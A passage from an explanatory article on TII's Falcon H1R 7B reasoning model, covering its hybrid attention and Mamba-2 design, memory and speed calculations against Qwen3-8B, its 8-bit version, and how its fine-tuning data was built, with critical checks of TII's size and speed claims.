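# Falcon H1R 7B: how TII's small hybrid reasoning model works and how well it performs

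## What TII released and what a reader needs to know first

Falcon H1R 7B is a small language model for problems that take many steps to solve, especially in mathematics. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute funded by the Abu Dhabi government, released it on 5 January 2026. It has about 7.6 billion parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model writes. TII's main claim is that it matches or beats reasoning models two to seven times its size.

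Anyone could download Falcon H1R 7B from the day it launched. TII's launch post, *Introducing Falcon H1R 7B*, linked to the full set of parameters on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It also linked to a quantized copy, which stores the parameters at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Both come under TII's own Falcon LLM licence. TII's *Falcon-H1R* collection on Hugging Face also has a chat demo and the technical report, *Falcon-H1R* (2026), by Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, which is the main source on how TII built and tested the model. On launch day, TII also announced three Arabic models in *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026).

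TII's press release said the model "in many cases, outperforms larger open-source AI models", with examples from Microsoft, Alibaba and NVIDIA. A day later the Malaysian news agency Bernama carried the release as *TII Launches Falcon Reasoning* (2026), with a bolder headline that called the model the best 7B model in the world. TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, spoke of "near-perfect scores on elite benchmarks" and of exceptionally low memory and energy use, in the version Aletihad printed as *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026). "Near-perfect" is fair for some of the tests (97.4% on a set of 500 competition problems) but badly wrong for others (36.3% on a set of olympiad problems). Chaabane and colleagues measured speed but give no figure for energy use. The technology site The Decoder, in *Abu Dhabi's TII claims its Falcon H1R 7B reasoning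 model matches rivals*, repeated the claim about larger models but warned that benchmark scores track real-world performance only loosely, especially for small models.

### TII and the Falcon line

TII belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council, the government body that oversees technology research in Abu Dhabi, according to TII's *About Technology Innovation Institute*. The government announced the institute in 2020 and promised it "committed long-term funding", according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Abu Dhabi unveils a pioneering global centre*. The institute's seven initial research areas included quantum research, cryptography and directed energy, but not language models. Language models have since become a matter of national prestige. Faisal al Bannai, who heads the council and advises the UAE's president, presented Falcon H1R as proof of the country's commitment to "open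 and responsible AI".

The first Falcon models, from 2023, were Transformers with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters. Most language models use this design. For each new token (a word or piece of a word), a Transformer uses information from all the earlier ones through a process called attention. Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* how TII trained the largest model on 3.5 trillion tokens, mostly web text, with up to 4,096 graphics processors (GPUs). They knew of an alternative to attention, the state-space model, which summarises the earlier tokens in a state of fixed size, but did not use it because nobody had shown that it worked at scale.

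A year later TII ran that experiment itself with Falcon Mamba 7B, which has no attention, only layers of a state-space type called Mamba. In *Falcon Mamba*, Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2024) trained it on 5.8 trillion tokens and reported an average of 64.1 on six standard tests, against 62.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a Transformer of similar size. The Falcon figure came from TII's own testing and the Llama figure from a public leaderboard, so the small gap is weak evidence that Falcon Mamba is better. Still, a model without attention had scored in the same range as good Transformers.

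In 2025, TII combined the two designs in Falcon-H1, which puts attention and Mamba side by side in every block of the network. The family ranges from 0.5 to 34 billion parameters. Falcon H1R is built on the 7B model, which has 7.59 billion parameters and which TII trained on about 12 trillion tokens, according to the technical report *Falcon-H1* (2025). TII trained the 2023 model of nearly the same size on 1.5 trillion. The claim to outdo larger models also dates from this generation, when TII said it had designed each Falcon-H1 model to match or exceed models at least twice its size.

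The model TII started from was good but uneven. In the comparison on TII's *Falcon H1 7B Base* page, it scored 34.7 on the hardest level of a competition-mathematics test, compared with 28.9 for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. It scored lower than Qwen3-8B on grade-school word problems, 73.5 to 83.0, and was 20 points behind on one of the programming tests.

### What a reasoning model does

The number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs before it generates any text. Each parameter takes two bytes at the precision TII used in training, so Falcon H1R 7B's 7.59 billion parameters take up about 15 gigabytes. A model with 47 billion parameters takes up 94 gigabytes, too much for a single 80-gigabyte GPU of the kind common in data centres. More parameters also increase the computation, since a model of this kind uses nearly all of them for every token.

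Falcon H1R generates text one token at a time from a vocabulary of 130,048 tokens. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, draws one and adds it to the text. Its context length, the most text it can handle at once, is 262,144 tokens, usually written as 256K. This includes both the prompt and the model's output.

After this first round of training, a model is called a base model. It has learned only to continue text, so TII's sample prompt for Falcon-H1-7B-Base is the opening of a story, "Once upon a time,". Given an exam question, a base model may answer it or may write another question. TII turned its base model into a reasoning model in two further stages. It first trained the model to imitate long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded the model for correct answers.

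Before it answers, Falcon H1R writes a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text between two markers that let software separate it from the answer. One sample problem on the model card, TII's *Falcon-H1R-7B*, is to find the least common multiple of two numbers whose product is 360 and whose greatest common divisor is 6. The trace might run roughly as follows. The product of two numbers equals their greatest common divisor times their least common multiple, so the least common multiple is 360 divided by 6, or 60. As a check, 12 and 30 have the product 360 and the greatest common divisor 6, and 60 is the smallest number that both divide. The model then writes the closing marker and gives the user the answer, 60.

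Writing the steps down helps because the model uses every token it has written as input when it generates the next one. Once the rule about products is in the text, the model only has to apply it, and it can test a candidate answer after writing one down. On a hard problem, the trace also includes failed approaches, and the model has to detect the failure and start over.

Because the model draws its tokens at random, it can get the same question right once and wrong the next time. Testers therefore put each question several times and report pass@1, the share of single attempts that are correct. If 15 of 16 attempts at the problem above end in 60 and one ends in 10, pass@1 on that problem is 15/16, or about 94%. For a whole test of N problems with k attempts at each, where cᵢ is the number of correct attempts at problem i, the score is

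pass@1 = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ / k).

This estimates how often the model will answer a question correctly on the first try.

### Why long traces make generation costly

The trace about 360 and 6 would take perhaps a hundred tokens, but competition problems take far more. Chaabane and colleagues report that the model's average response settled at about 20,000 tokens during reinforcement learning. On the mathematics contests, where an answer may be a single number, they let it write up to 65,536 tokens per response. At the usual rule of thumb of three English words to four tokens, that limit is about 49,000 words, the length of a short novel.

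A model can read a long prompt quickly because it processes all the tokens in parallel, but it writes more slowly because each new token depends on the one before. In a Transformer, writing also slows as the text grows, because the model must read stored data on all the earlier tokens, called the KV cache, to produce each new one. Zuo and colleagues explain that both the memory and the time per token therefore grow in proportion to the length of the text. Over a whole trace, the total number of these reads grows with the square of the length, from about 200 million for 20,000 tokens to 800 million for 40,000. A state-space layer has no such cache, which makes a hybrid of the two designs appealing for generating long traces with less memory and time.

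TII reports in its launch post that the model generates about 1,000 tokens per second per GPU when it works on 32 answers at once. At that rate, a 20,000-token trace uses about 20 seconds of GPU time. Sixteen attempts of that length at each of 30 problems come to 9.6 million tokens, or about two hours and 40 minutes on one GPU. That is practical for a test, but for a service with many users, or for methods that sample hundreds of traces per question, the length of the traces becomes the main expense.

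Output length also matters for the size claim. The computation needed for an answer is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A model half the size of its rival that writes twice as many tokens saves memory but needs about as much computation. A comparison should therefore include the number of tokens per answer as well as accuracy and parameter count.

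### Three tests that recur

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. It has 30 problems a year, each with a whole-number answer. In LiveCodeBench, the model has to solve programming tasks from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces in Python. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

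TII sampled 16 answers to each AIME question, three for LiveCodeBench and five for GPQA-Diamond. Taking 16 is sensible because AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so the score from a single run would vary a lot. But repeated sampling doesn't add new problems, so a model that happens to suit that year's set will still look better than it is.

### The size claim in TII's words

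TII qualified its claim to the press with "in many cases." In the launch post, it dropped that qualifier and wrote that the model consistently matches or outperforms "state‑of‑the‑art reasoning models that are 2–7× larger."

The size multiples are based on rounding Falcon H1R down to 7 billion parameters, and they are lower with its actual 7.59 billion. The rivals' sizes here are the round numbers in their names.

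| Rival | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Multiple of 7 | Multiple of 7.59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | Microsoft | 14 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker | ServiceNow | 15 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI | 20 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 32 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Nemotron-H-47B-Reasoning | NVIDIA | 47 | 6.7 | 6.2 |

TII also tested two models of about Falcon H1R's size, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which the claim doesn't cover. In the technical report, Chaabane and colleagues make the full claim that Falcon H1R "consistently matches or outperforms models that are two to seven times larger" on "reasoning-intensive benchmarks", and they name all five models in the table.

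## How the model combines attention and Mamba, and what that does to memory and speed

The size claim compares only parameter counts, but a reasoning model also needs memory for the text it has already written. When it works on many long answers at once, that text can take up several times as much memory as the parameters. TII designed the Falcon-H1 family, which includes Falcon H1R, to reduce this memory use. In each of the model's 44 layers, attention and a Mamba-2 state-space component process the same input in parallel.

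### Attention and the KV cache

Inside the model, each token is a vector, a list of 3,072 numbers. An attention layer multiplies this vector by matrices learned in training to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the new token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and uses the results to mix their values. Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, a study from Meta, give the formula as

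Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and dₖ is the length of one key, which is 128 in Falcon H1R. For a new token, the layer multiplies the query with each key to get one score per token, then divides the scores by √128 so that they don't get too large. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the weighted average of the values.

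A layer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own matrices. Falcon H1R has 12 query heads per layer but only two key-value heads, so six query heads share each set of keys and values. This sharing, called grouped-query attention, is common in recent models, though two key-value heads is a low number.

The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the model computes them once and keeps them all in the KV cache. Token 20,000 can still use the exact key and value of token 5, which makes attention good at looking up details such as a number from the problem statement or an equation from several pages back. Keeping every key and value also makes the cache grow with each token.

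### The Mamba-2 recurrence

A Mamba-2 layer keeps a running summary of the text. It splits its input into channels, and each channel has a state of 256 numbers that the layer updates once per token. With the time index that Bae and colleagues use, the update in *Falcon-H1* is

hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ xₜ Bₜ

yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ + D xₜ

In the first line, xₜ is the channel's input for the current token and hₜ is the state. The layer shrinks the old state by the factor aₜ and adds the new input, which the vector Bₜ spreads over the state's 256 numbers. In the second line, the layer computes the output by weighting the state's numbers with the vector Cₜ, summing them, and adding the input multiplied by D.

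The shrinking factor is aₜ = exp(−Δₜ eᴬ), which always lies between 0 and 1. Δₜ therefore controls both writing and forgetting. When Δₜ is large, the layer writes the new token strongly and erases much of the earlier state, and when it is close to zero, the state barely changes. The layer computes Δₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from each token, whereas A and D are fixed after training. Earlier state-space models used fixed values throughout, so they could not treat an important token differently from a filler word.

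The layer retains information longer when aₜ is closer to 1. If aₜ stays at 0.9, a token's contribution falls to 35% after ten more tokens and to almost nothing after 100. At 0.999, 37% remains after 1,000 tokens. TII also used aₜ to separate documents in training. It packed unrelated documents into one long sequence and added −80 to the exponent at the start of each, which reduces aₜ to about 10⁻³⁵ and erases the state.

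Written out over a whole text, the recurrence looks a lot like attention. The weight of an earlier token s in the output at token t is

Cₜ · Bₛ × Δₛ × (aₛ₊₁ × … × aₜ)

so C works like a query and B like a key. There is no softmax, however, and the weight decays with distance. The layer also has no need to store each token's B and x, since the state already holds their sum. In training, this form lets a GPU process a text in chunks of 256 tokens instead of one token at a time.

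When the model writes, updating Mamba's state takes as much computation at token 100,000 as at token 100. But the state has only 256 numbers per channel to summarise all the earlier text, so details get lost. Bae and colleagues tested this by hiding a seven-digit number in a long text and asking models to repeat it. The models had about a billion parameters, and the team had trained them on texts of 8,000 tokens. The pure Mamba model often failed when the number was far back. The pure Transformer failed almost completely once the text was longer than those in training. Models with both kinds of layer could still find the number in texts about one and a half times the training length.

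### One token's path through a block

TII gives the dimensions of the 7B model in *Falcon-H1*, and Chaabane and colleagues repeat them for Falcon H1R. The later training changed the parameter values but not the design.

| Property | Falcon H1R 7B |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.59 billion |
| Layers (blocks) | 44 |
| Width (numbers per token) | 3,072 |
| Attention heads | 12 query, 2 key-value |
| Mamba-2 heads | 24 |
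| Size of each head | 128 |
| State size per Mamba channel | 256 |
| Context length | 262,144 tokens |

In the *Falcon-H1* code in vLLM, open-source software for running language models, each block first rescales a token's 3,072 numbers to a standard size and gives a copy to each branch. The attention branch computes 12 queries, two keys and two values. It adds the keys and values to the cache, applies the attention formula and turns the resulting 1,536 numbers back into a vector of 3,072.

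The Mamba branch multiplies its copy by one large matrix to get 6,680 numbers. These are 3,072 channel inputs (24 heads of 128), 3,072 gate values, 256 numbers each for B and C, and one Δ for each head. A short convolution then mixes the inputs, B and C with those of the three preceding tokens. The branch updates its states, computes outputs from them, multiplies the outputs by the gate values and turns the result into a vector of 3,072 numbers.

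The block adds the two branches' outputs to the vector it started with. A feed-forward network then processes the sum, handling each token separately. The block adds the result to that sum and passes the new vector to the next block. After the 44th block, the model converts the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

*Falcon-H1* describes the two branches' outputs as concatenated, whereas the vLLM code adds them. These are mathematically equivalent, because joining two vectors end to end and multiplying by one matrix gives the same result as multiplying each vector by its own part of the matrix and adding the results. The branches are parallel in how data flows through them, but the code runs the attention branch first and then the Mamba branch.

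Based on the model's dimensions, attention accounts for only about 7% of the parameters in each block. Each block has about 154 million parameters, excluding the vocabulary matrices. About 11 million are in attention, about 30 million (19%) are in the Mamba branch, and the other 113 million or so are in the feed-forward part.

### How TII divided up the block

To choose these proportions, TII trained small models with about 1.2 billion parameters and 60 layers, each on 70 billion tokens, and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. It divided the block's capacity into eight chunks with roughly equal numbers of parameters and shared them among attention, Mamba and the feed-forward part. It tried all 21 splits that gave each part at least one chunk.

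Giving attention more chunks clearly raised the loss, while moving chunks between Mamba and the feed-forward part had a much weaker effect. TII then fixed attention at one chunk and compared three arrangements of the block: all three parts side by side, attention and Mamba side by side followed by the feed-forward part, and all three in sequence. The second arrangement gave the lowest loss, with two chunks for Mamba, one for attention and five for the feed-forward part. The best share for Mamba fell from three chunks to one as the arrangement became more sequential, and TII can't explain why.

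TII says the Falcon-H1 models follow this 2:1:5 split with slight deviations, but the 7B model's attention share is only 7%. That is well below one-eighth, the lowest share in the experiment, so TII was extrapolating from its own results. The experiment also doesn't show that less attention is better in general, because TII tested no model without attention or without Mamba and judged the models by loss alone. It also gave attention more capacity by adding query heads while keeping the number of key-value heads fixed.

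Bae and colleagues found the opposite. Giving attention a larger share of their hybrid blocks improved quality, and they concluded that attention may matter more than Mamba. They recommend an equal split to balance quality and speed. The results may conflict because TII's extra query heads all had to use the same few keys and values, which limited how much they could help. Neither team tested this explanation. On present evidence, Falcon H1R's small attention share is a reasonable choice for speed, but it may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

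TII gave up training speed to use a larger Mamba state. In its tests, a larger state improved accuracy, but training was fastest at a state size of about 16. TII chose 256 because it had tested only on texts of 2,048 tokens and expected longer texts to need a larger state. In its May 2025 launch post for the Falcon-H1 family, TII described the loss of efficiency from a larger state as mild.

TII also had to balance depth against speed. It compared five model shapes, each with 1.5 billion parameters, ranging from 30 wide layers to 87 narrow ones. The deepest performed best, but it trained 25% to 30% slower than the shallowest, and generation slowed by a similar amount. In a design with attention in every layer, each additional layer also enlarges the cache.

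The attention branch uses an unusually high base frequency, a choice that seems to depend on having Mamba alongside it. Attention by itself ignores word order, so most models rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on each token's position. The base frequency is a constant that sets how slowly the slowest of these rotations turn. TII began training the 7B and 34B models with the usual value of 10,000, but their scores dropped when it doubled the length of the training texts from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens. Raising the base frequency to a million fixed this, and after further tests on the 0.5B model TII settled on 100 billion. TII hypothesizes that the Mamba branch already tracks the order of nearby tokens, which frees attention to work over long distances. It did not check whether a pure Transformer would also benefit.

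### Hybrids that alternate their layers

Most hybrid models alternate between the two mechanisms rather than running both in every layer, with ratios such as one attention layer for every five or seven Mamba layers. Only the attention layers then need a growing cache. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba model, six of the 24 layers use attention and the rest use a method related to Mamba that has a fixed-size state.

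Bae and colleagues compared the approaches using models of about a billion parameters, all trained on the same 60 billion tokens. Unlike Falcon's, their side-by-side design has attention in only two of its 13 layers, and the other 11 are pure Mamba. The cache sizes are for a text of 8,000 tokens.

| Model in Bae and colleagues | Layers with attention | Loss | Average accuracy | Cache (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
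| Transformer | 16 of 16 | 2.750 | 52.0% | 256 |
| Mamba | 0 of 13 | 2.758 | 52.3% | 13 |
| Alternating hybrid | 2 of 13 | 2.735 | 53.3% | 43 |
| Side-by-side hybrid | 2 of 13 | 2.728 | 54.7% | 38 |

Both hybrids beat both pure designs, and the side-by-side version did best. Bae and colleagues also rebuilt the Falcon-H1 block and used it in every layer, as TII does, but with an equal split between attention and Mamba. It reached a loss of 2.718 and an accuracy of 53.6%, again better than the Transformer. Their best variant of the block, which rescales the two branches' outputs and subtracts one from the other, reached 2.712 and 54.9%. These independent results support the side-by-side design, although TII's way of joining the branches was not the best one tested.

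These results also show that a hybrid can do well with far less attention than Falcon has. If only seven of Falcon's 44 layers had attention, its KV cache would be less than a sixth of its current size. TII put attention and Mamba side by side in all 44 layers, but published no comparison with a model that alternates attention layers and Mamba layers.

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) tests whether a trained hybrid uses both of its parts by switching off one branch at a time in Falcon-H1-0.5B, the smallest model in the family. The full model scored 56.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. It scored 22.4% without Mamba and 22.8% without attention. On grade-school mathematics, its score fell from 40% to 3% without Mamba and to zero without attention.

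The two branches differed more in how much they helped the model predict ordinary text. Perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse, increased 53-fold without Mamba but only 3.2-fold without attention. This suggests that the model relies mainly on Mamba to continue a text but still needs attention to answer questions. The test scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because average accuracy fell just as far when Borobia and colleagues switched off the same number of branches at random. A model trained with two branches can break when it loses either one, even if a model trained with only one would have done fine.

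### How much memory a long answer takes

For each token, every layer of Falcon H1R stores one key and one value for each of its two key-value heads. Each is 128 numbers long, and each number takes two bytes at 16-bit precision. Over the whole model, that comes to

44 layers × 2 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 45,056 bytes per token

An answer of 32,768 tokens therefore needs a cache of about 1.5 gigabytes. The Mamba states take up

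44 layers × 24 heads × 128 channels × 256 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 69 megabytes

regardless of the length of the text. The short convolution needs about another megabyte. In vLLM the precision of the states is a separate setting, and 32-bit numbers would double the 69 megabytes to 138.

Qwen3-8B, the Transformer that TII used for its speed test, has 36 layers with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, according to Alibaba's published configuration. The same calculation gives 147,456 bytes per token.

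| | Falcon H1R 7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with a KV cache | 44 | 36 |
| Key-value heads per layer | 2 | 8 |
| Cache per token | 45,056 bytes | 147,456 bytes |
| Cache at 32,768 tokens | 1.48 GB | 4.83 GB |
| Mamba states | 0.07 GB | none |
| Total at 32,768 tokens | 1.55 GB | 4.83 GB |
| Total at 65,536 tokens | 3.02 GB | 9.66 GB |

Falcon H1R needs about a third as much memory per answer as Qwen3-8B. Once the parameters are loaded on an 80-gigabyte GPU, there would be room for about 41 answers of 32,768 tokens at once, compared with 13 for Qwen3-8B. In practice both numbers would be lower, because the software also needs working memory. The difference matters most for methods that sample many answers to the same question, up to 512 in TII's tests.

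This saving comes from having two key-value heads in each layer instead of eight. Mamba does not contribute to it directly, because all 44 layers of Falcon H1R still have a cache that grows with the text, and Falcon has eight more layers than Qwen3-8B. A pure Transformer with 44 layers and two key-value heads of the same size in each layer would need the same cache, and would not need the 69 megabytes for Mamba states. With eight key-value heads per layer, Falcon's cache would take 180,224 bytes per token, more than Qwen3-8B's.

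Mamba may still be the reason the model can work with so few key-value heads. A Transformer carries information between tokens only through attention, so cutting its keys and values to a quarter could hurt it more than it hurts a hybrid, which also has Mamba. This explanation is plausible and fits TII's finding that a small share of attention was enough, but TII has not published a test of it at this size.

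An alternating design would save more memory. Even with eight key-value heads per attention layer, a model with Falcon's 44 layers but attention in only seven of them would need just 28,672 bytes per token, or 0.94 gigabytes at 32,768 tokens.

### The speed test against Qwen3-8B

Chaabane and colleagues compared how fast Falcon H1R and Qwen3-8B generate text on NVIDIA H100 GPUs, running both in vLLM. They varied the batch size, the number of answers generated at once, from 2 to 128. They tested two workloads, one with a 512-token prompt and a 32,000-token answer and the other with an 8,000-token prompt and a 16,000-token answer, and averaged the results.

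They also chose the fastest way to spread each model over the GPUs. At batch size 2, each model ran on one GPU, and at 8 and 16, each was split across two. From 32 upwards, they used four GPUs, splitting one copy of Qwen3-8B across all four but running two copies of Falcon H1R, each on two GPUs. This is probably because Falcon's two key-value heads divide evenly between two GPUs but not among four. Tuning each model separately is fair, since anyone running these models at scale would do the same.

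Falcon H1R generated 20% to 100% more tokens per second than Qwen3-8B, with the clearest advantage at larger batches. According to TII's launch post, Falcon H1R reached about 1,500 tokens per second per GPU at batch 64 with short prompts and long answers, nearly double Qwen3-8B's rate. With longer prompts, it reached about 1,800, while Qwen3-8B stayed below 900.

These speeds are totals over all the answers being generated at once, so each user would see a much lower speed. If the figure of 1,500 tokens per second per GPU comes from the four-GPU arrangement, the GPUs together produced 6,000 tokens per second for 64 answers, or about 94 per answer. At that speed, a 32,000-token answer would take nearly six minutes.

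TII credits the hybrid design for the speed, but a rough count of memory traffic suggests that the number of key-value heads explains most of it. To write one more token for every answer in a batch, the GPUs have to read the parameters once per copy of the model, plus the whole cache of every answer. For 64 answers, each halfway to 32,768 tokens, Qwen3-8B has to read about 171 gigabytes, of which 155 are cache. Falcon H1R moves about 86 gigabytes: 30 for its two copies of the parameters, 47 for the cache, and 9 for reading and rewriting the Mamba states. Qwen3-8B therefore moves almost exactly twice as much data, which is close to the speed ratio TII measured.

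If Falcon H1R had eight key-value heads per layer, it would have to move about 228 gigabytes and would probably be slower than Qwen3-8B. This estimate leaves out computation and communication between GPUs, so it isn't conclusive. But it means that a Transformer with a similarly small cache could have been about as fast, and TII did not test one.

TII also did not include another hybrid in its speed test, although one of the rivals in its size claim, NVIDIA's Nemotron-H-47B-Reasoning, also combines Mamba and attention. The test shows that Falcon H1R is faster than one popular Transformer of about the same size. It does not show whether side-by-side branches are faster than alternating layers, or account for how many tokens each model needs per answer.

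The speed advantage may disappear on short texts. TII tested the larger Falcon-H1-34B against Qwen2.5-32B, another Alibaba Transformer, on two H100s, processing 32 texts at a time. The Transformer was slightly faster on short texts, which TII attributes to engineers having spent years optimising attention in software like vLLM and much less time on Mamba. As the texts grew towards 262,000 tokens, Falcon-H1-34B became up to four times as fast at reading and eight times as fast at writing. Those are the highest speedups TII reports for the family, but they apply to a different model from Falcon H1R and to texts four times as long as the longest answers in H1R's mathematics tests.

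### The 8-bit version

TII and NVIDIA also released a version of Falcon H1R in FP8, a format that stores each number in one byte instead of two. They converted the model without retraining it. They ran 512 sample texts through it to measure how large the numbers get, then chose one scaling factor for each matrix so that its values fit the smaller format.

The parameters shrank by 44%, from 14.2 to 7.9 gigabytes. (The 14.2 is the earlier figure of 15 gigabytes in binary units.) They didn't shrink by half, probably because the large vocabulary matrices stayed at 16 bits. TII also converted the KV cache, reducing it to 22,528 bytes per token, or 0.74 gigabytes at 32,768 tokens. For long answers in large batches, the smaller cache helps more than the smaller parameters.

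On a single H100, the FP8 version was 20% to 22% faster with short prompts and 8,000-token answers, and 24% to 31% faster when the prompts were also 8,000 tokens long. At batch size 32, it generated 2,682 tokens per second with the short prompts and 2,220 with the long ones. These rates are not comparable with those in the test against Qwen3-8B, because the answers in that test were at least twice as long and large batches ran on four GPUs. TII claims a speedup of up to 1.5 times in its summary, but the largest throughput gain it reports is 1.31 times.

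TII also simulated a chat service on one H200, a newer GPU with more memory, using 1,000-token prompts and answers. A single user got 189 tokens per second instead of 157. With 64 users, total output rose 13%, from 4,031 to 4,544 tokens per second, and the wait for the first token fell from 954 to 686 milliseconds.

| Test | 16-bit | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 83.1% | 82.3% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 68.6% | 67.6% |
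| GPQA-Diamond | 61.3% | 61.2% |

The losses in accuracy are small. If TII again sampled 16 answers to each of the 30 AIME problems, a drop of 0.8 points is about four answers out of 480, which could easily be chance. But all three scores fell, and the two AIME scores TII reports for voting among 128 sampled answers also fell, by 1.3 and 2 points. The model probably does lose about a point of accuracy, which most users would accept in exchange for halving the memory.

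### No Transformer trained on the same data

The memory figures can be calculated from the model's dimensions, and anyone with the GPUs can repeat the speed test. It is much harder to tell whether the hybrid design also makes Falcon H1R better at mathematics. To find out, TII would have to train a pure Transformer of the same size on the same 12 trillion tokens and put it through the same two stages of reasoning training, and it has not published such a comparison. Chaabane and colleagues ran many experiments on the supervised fine-tuning stage, varying the learning rate, the choice of worked solutions and the mix of subjects, but they used the same hybrid model throughout.

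The other models in TII's benchmark tables can't substitute for that missing model. Qwen3-8B differs from Falcon H1R in design, training data, reasoning training and vocabulary, and any of these could be the reason if Falcon scores higher. TII's own writing points towards the data. TII states in *Falcon-H1* that the capabilities of language models "come mainly from the training data", and Chaabane and colleagues stress data curation and training strategy when they explain their reasoning scores.

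The same gap makes it hard to judge the design's possible weaknesses. TII tested Falcon-H1-34B on recall tasks, in which a model has to find particular items in a long text. It scored 100% at 8,000 tokens, like its rivals. It then fell to 81% at 65,000 tokens and 57% at 131,000, while Qwen3-32B scored 97% and 86%. The fixed-size state and small share of attention are an obvious possible cause, but TII blames the mix of training data. It points out that, at 131,000 tokens, the model scored best of the four it compared at answering questions from retrieved documents. Without a Transformer trained on the same texts, neither explanation can be ruled out.

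The comparison by Bae and colleagues comes closest to a controlled test. Their rebuilt Falcon-H1 block scored an average of 1.6 points higher than a Transformer trained on the same data, which gives reason to expect that the hybrid design doesn't reduce accuracy and may improve it slightly. But their models had about a seventh of Falcon H1R's parameters and were trained on one two-hundredth as much text as its base model. The tests were also short, mostly covering common sense and basic science, and none required a long reasoning trace.

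## How the model learned to reason from worked solutions

Falcon H1R learned to write long reasoning traces by imitating about 3.1 million examples, most of them worked solutions that another model had written. Chaabane and colleagues credit this stage, supervised fine-tuning, with most of the model's gains in reasoning.

In fine-tuning, the loss for a problem x adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token yₜ of the worked solution, based on the problem and the tokens before it:

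loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A token adds 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if the model gave it 1%. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which makes the model more likely to write the tokens in the solution. The formula does not depend on whether the solution is right, so TII had to control quality by choosing which examples to use.

TII trained the model on worked solutions before using reinforcement learning because earlier research suggested that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach. On that view, new ways of solving problems have to come from the worked solutions. But Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in the NVIDIA study *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* that reinforcement learning also increased the share of problems a model solved at least once in many attempts.

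### From problems to training examples

TII collected problems and requests in mathematics, programming, science, instruction following, tool calling and general chat. It favoured algorithmic programming problems, mainly in Python and C++. In mathematics and science, it favoured problems with known answers and used a language model as a judge only when a problem had no known answer.

The choice of sources can matter a great deal. The best evidence comes from *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), which reports more than 1,000 experiments on what makes a good public dataset for reasoning. In each experiment, the researchers typically fine-tuned the same 7B model from Alibaba on 31,600 examples and changed one step in building the dataset. The best and worst sources of programming questions differed by 17 points in average score. Using the two best sources gave an average score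 of 41.3, compared with 36.4 for a mixture of 16. TII describes its own collection as diverse but reports no test of individual sources.

A teacher model, which TII does not name, then wrote several solutions to each problem. TII checked the mathematics by comparing the final answers with the known ones, using a language model and Math-Verify, a program that can recognise different forms of the same expression. It checked answers to factual questions against official websites where it could. It discarded wrong solutions, except for some to particularly hard problems, and kept solutions that are difficult to check, such as proofs of theorems. It made these exceptions to show Falcon H1R more complex reasoning.

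TII also removed examples with an empty trace or no final answer, programs with syntax errors, and tool calls that did not work reliably. In conversations with several turns, it deleted the earlier traces and trained the model only on the last reply, because chat software also drops old traces. It kept the reasoning at every turn in tool-calling examples, since the model may need a tool at any point.

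### Weighting by difficulty

TII judged difficulty by pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem, or by the length of the trace. It gave hard problems a weight of 1.25 to 1.75 and medium problems a weight of 1. It gave easy problems a weight of 0.5, or removed them if they no longer helped. If a dataset had equal numbers of hard, medium and easy problems, with weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, half of the examples used in training would be hard and a sixth would be easy.

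The weights probably determine how often an example appears in training, because TII says it added software for mixing data in chosen proportions and its loss formula has no term for difficulty. TII does not publish the cut-offs between the difficulty levels, and it describes the benefit as "notable performance boosts" without giving a number.

Other researchers have also favored harder questions or longer responses. Guha and colleagues improved average scores by about 6% in programming by keeping the questions that a language model rated hardest, and by about 4% in mathematics by keeping the questions that drew the longest responses. Liu and colleagues removed some of the problems with responses of about 2,000 tokens or less.

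Length is an imperfect measure of difficulty, however. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), cites research in which the length of the traces mattered more than the difficulty of the problems. Some of TII's gain may therefore come from the longer traces, but a model that imitates long traces also writes long answers, which take more compute to generate.

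### The data mix and training settings

Mathematics makes up more than half of the final mix. The "other" group consists of instruction following, chat, safety and tool calling.

| Subject | Examples | Tokens | Share of tokens | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.74 million | 17.1 billion | 56.8% | 9,800 |
| Programming | 840,000 | 9.0 billion | 29.8% | 10,700 |
| Science | 310,000 | 2.1 billion | 7.1% | 6,800 |
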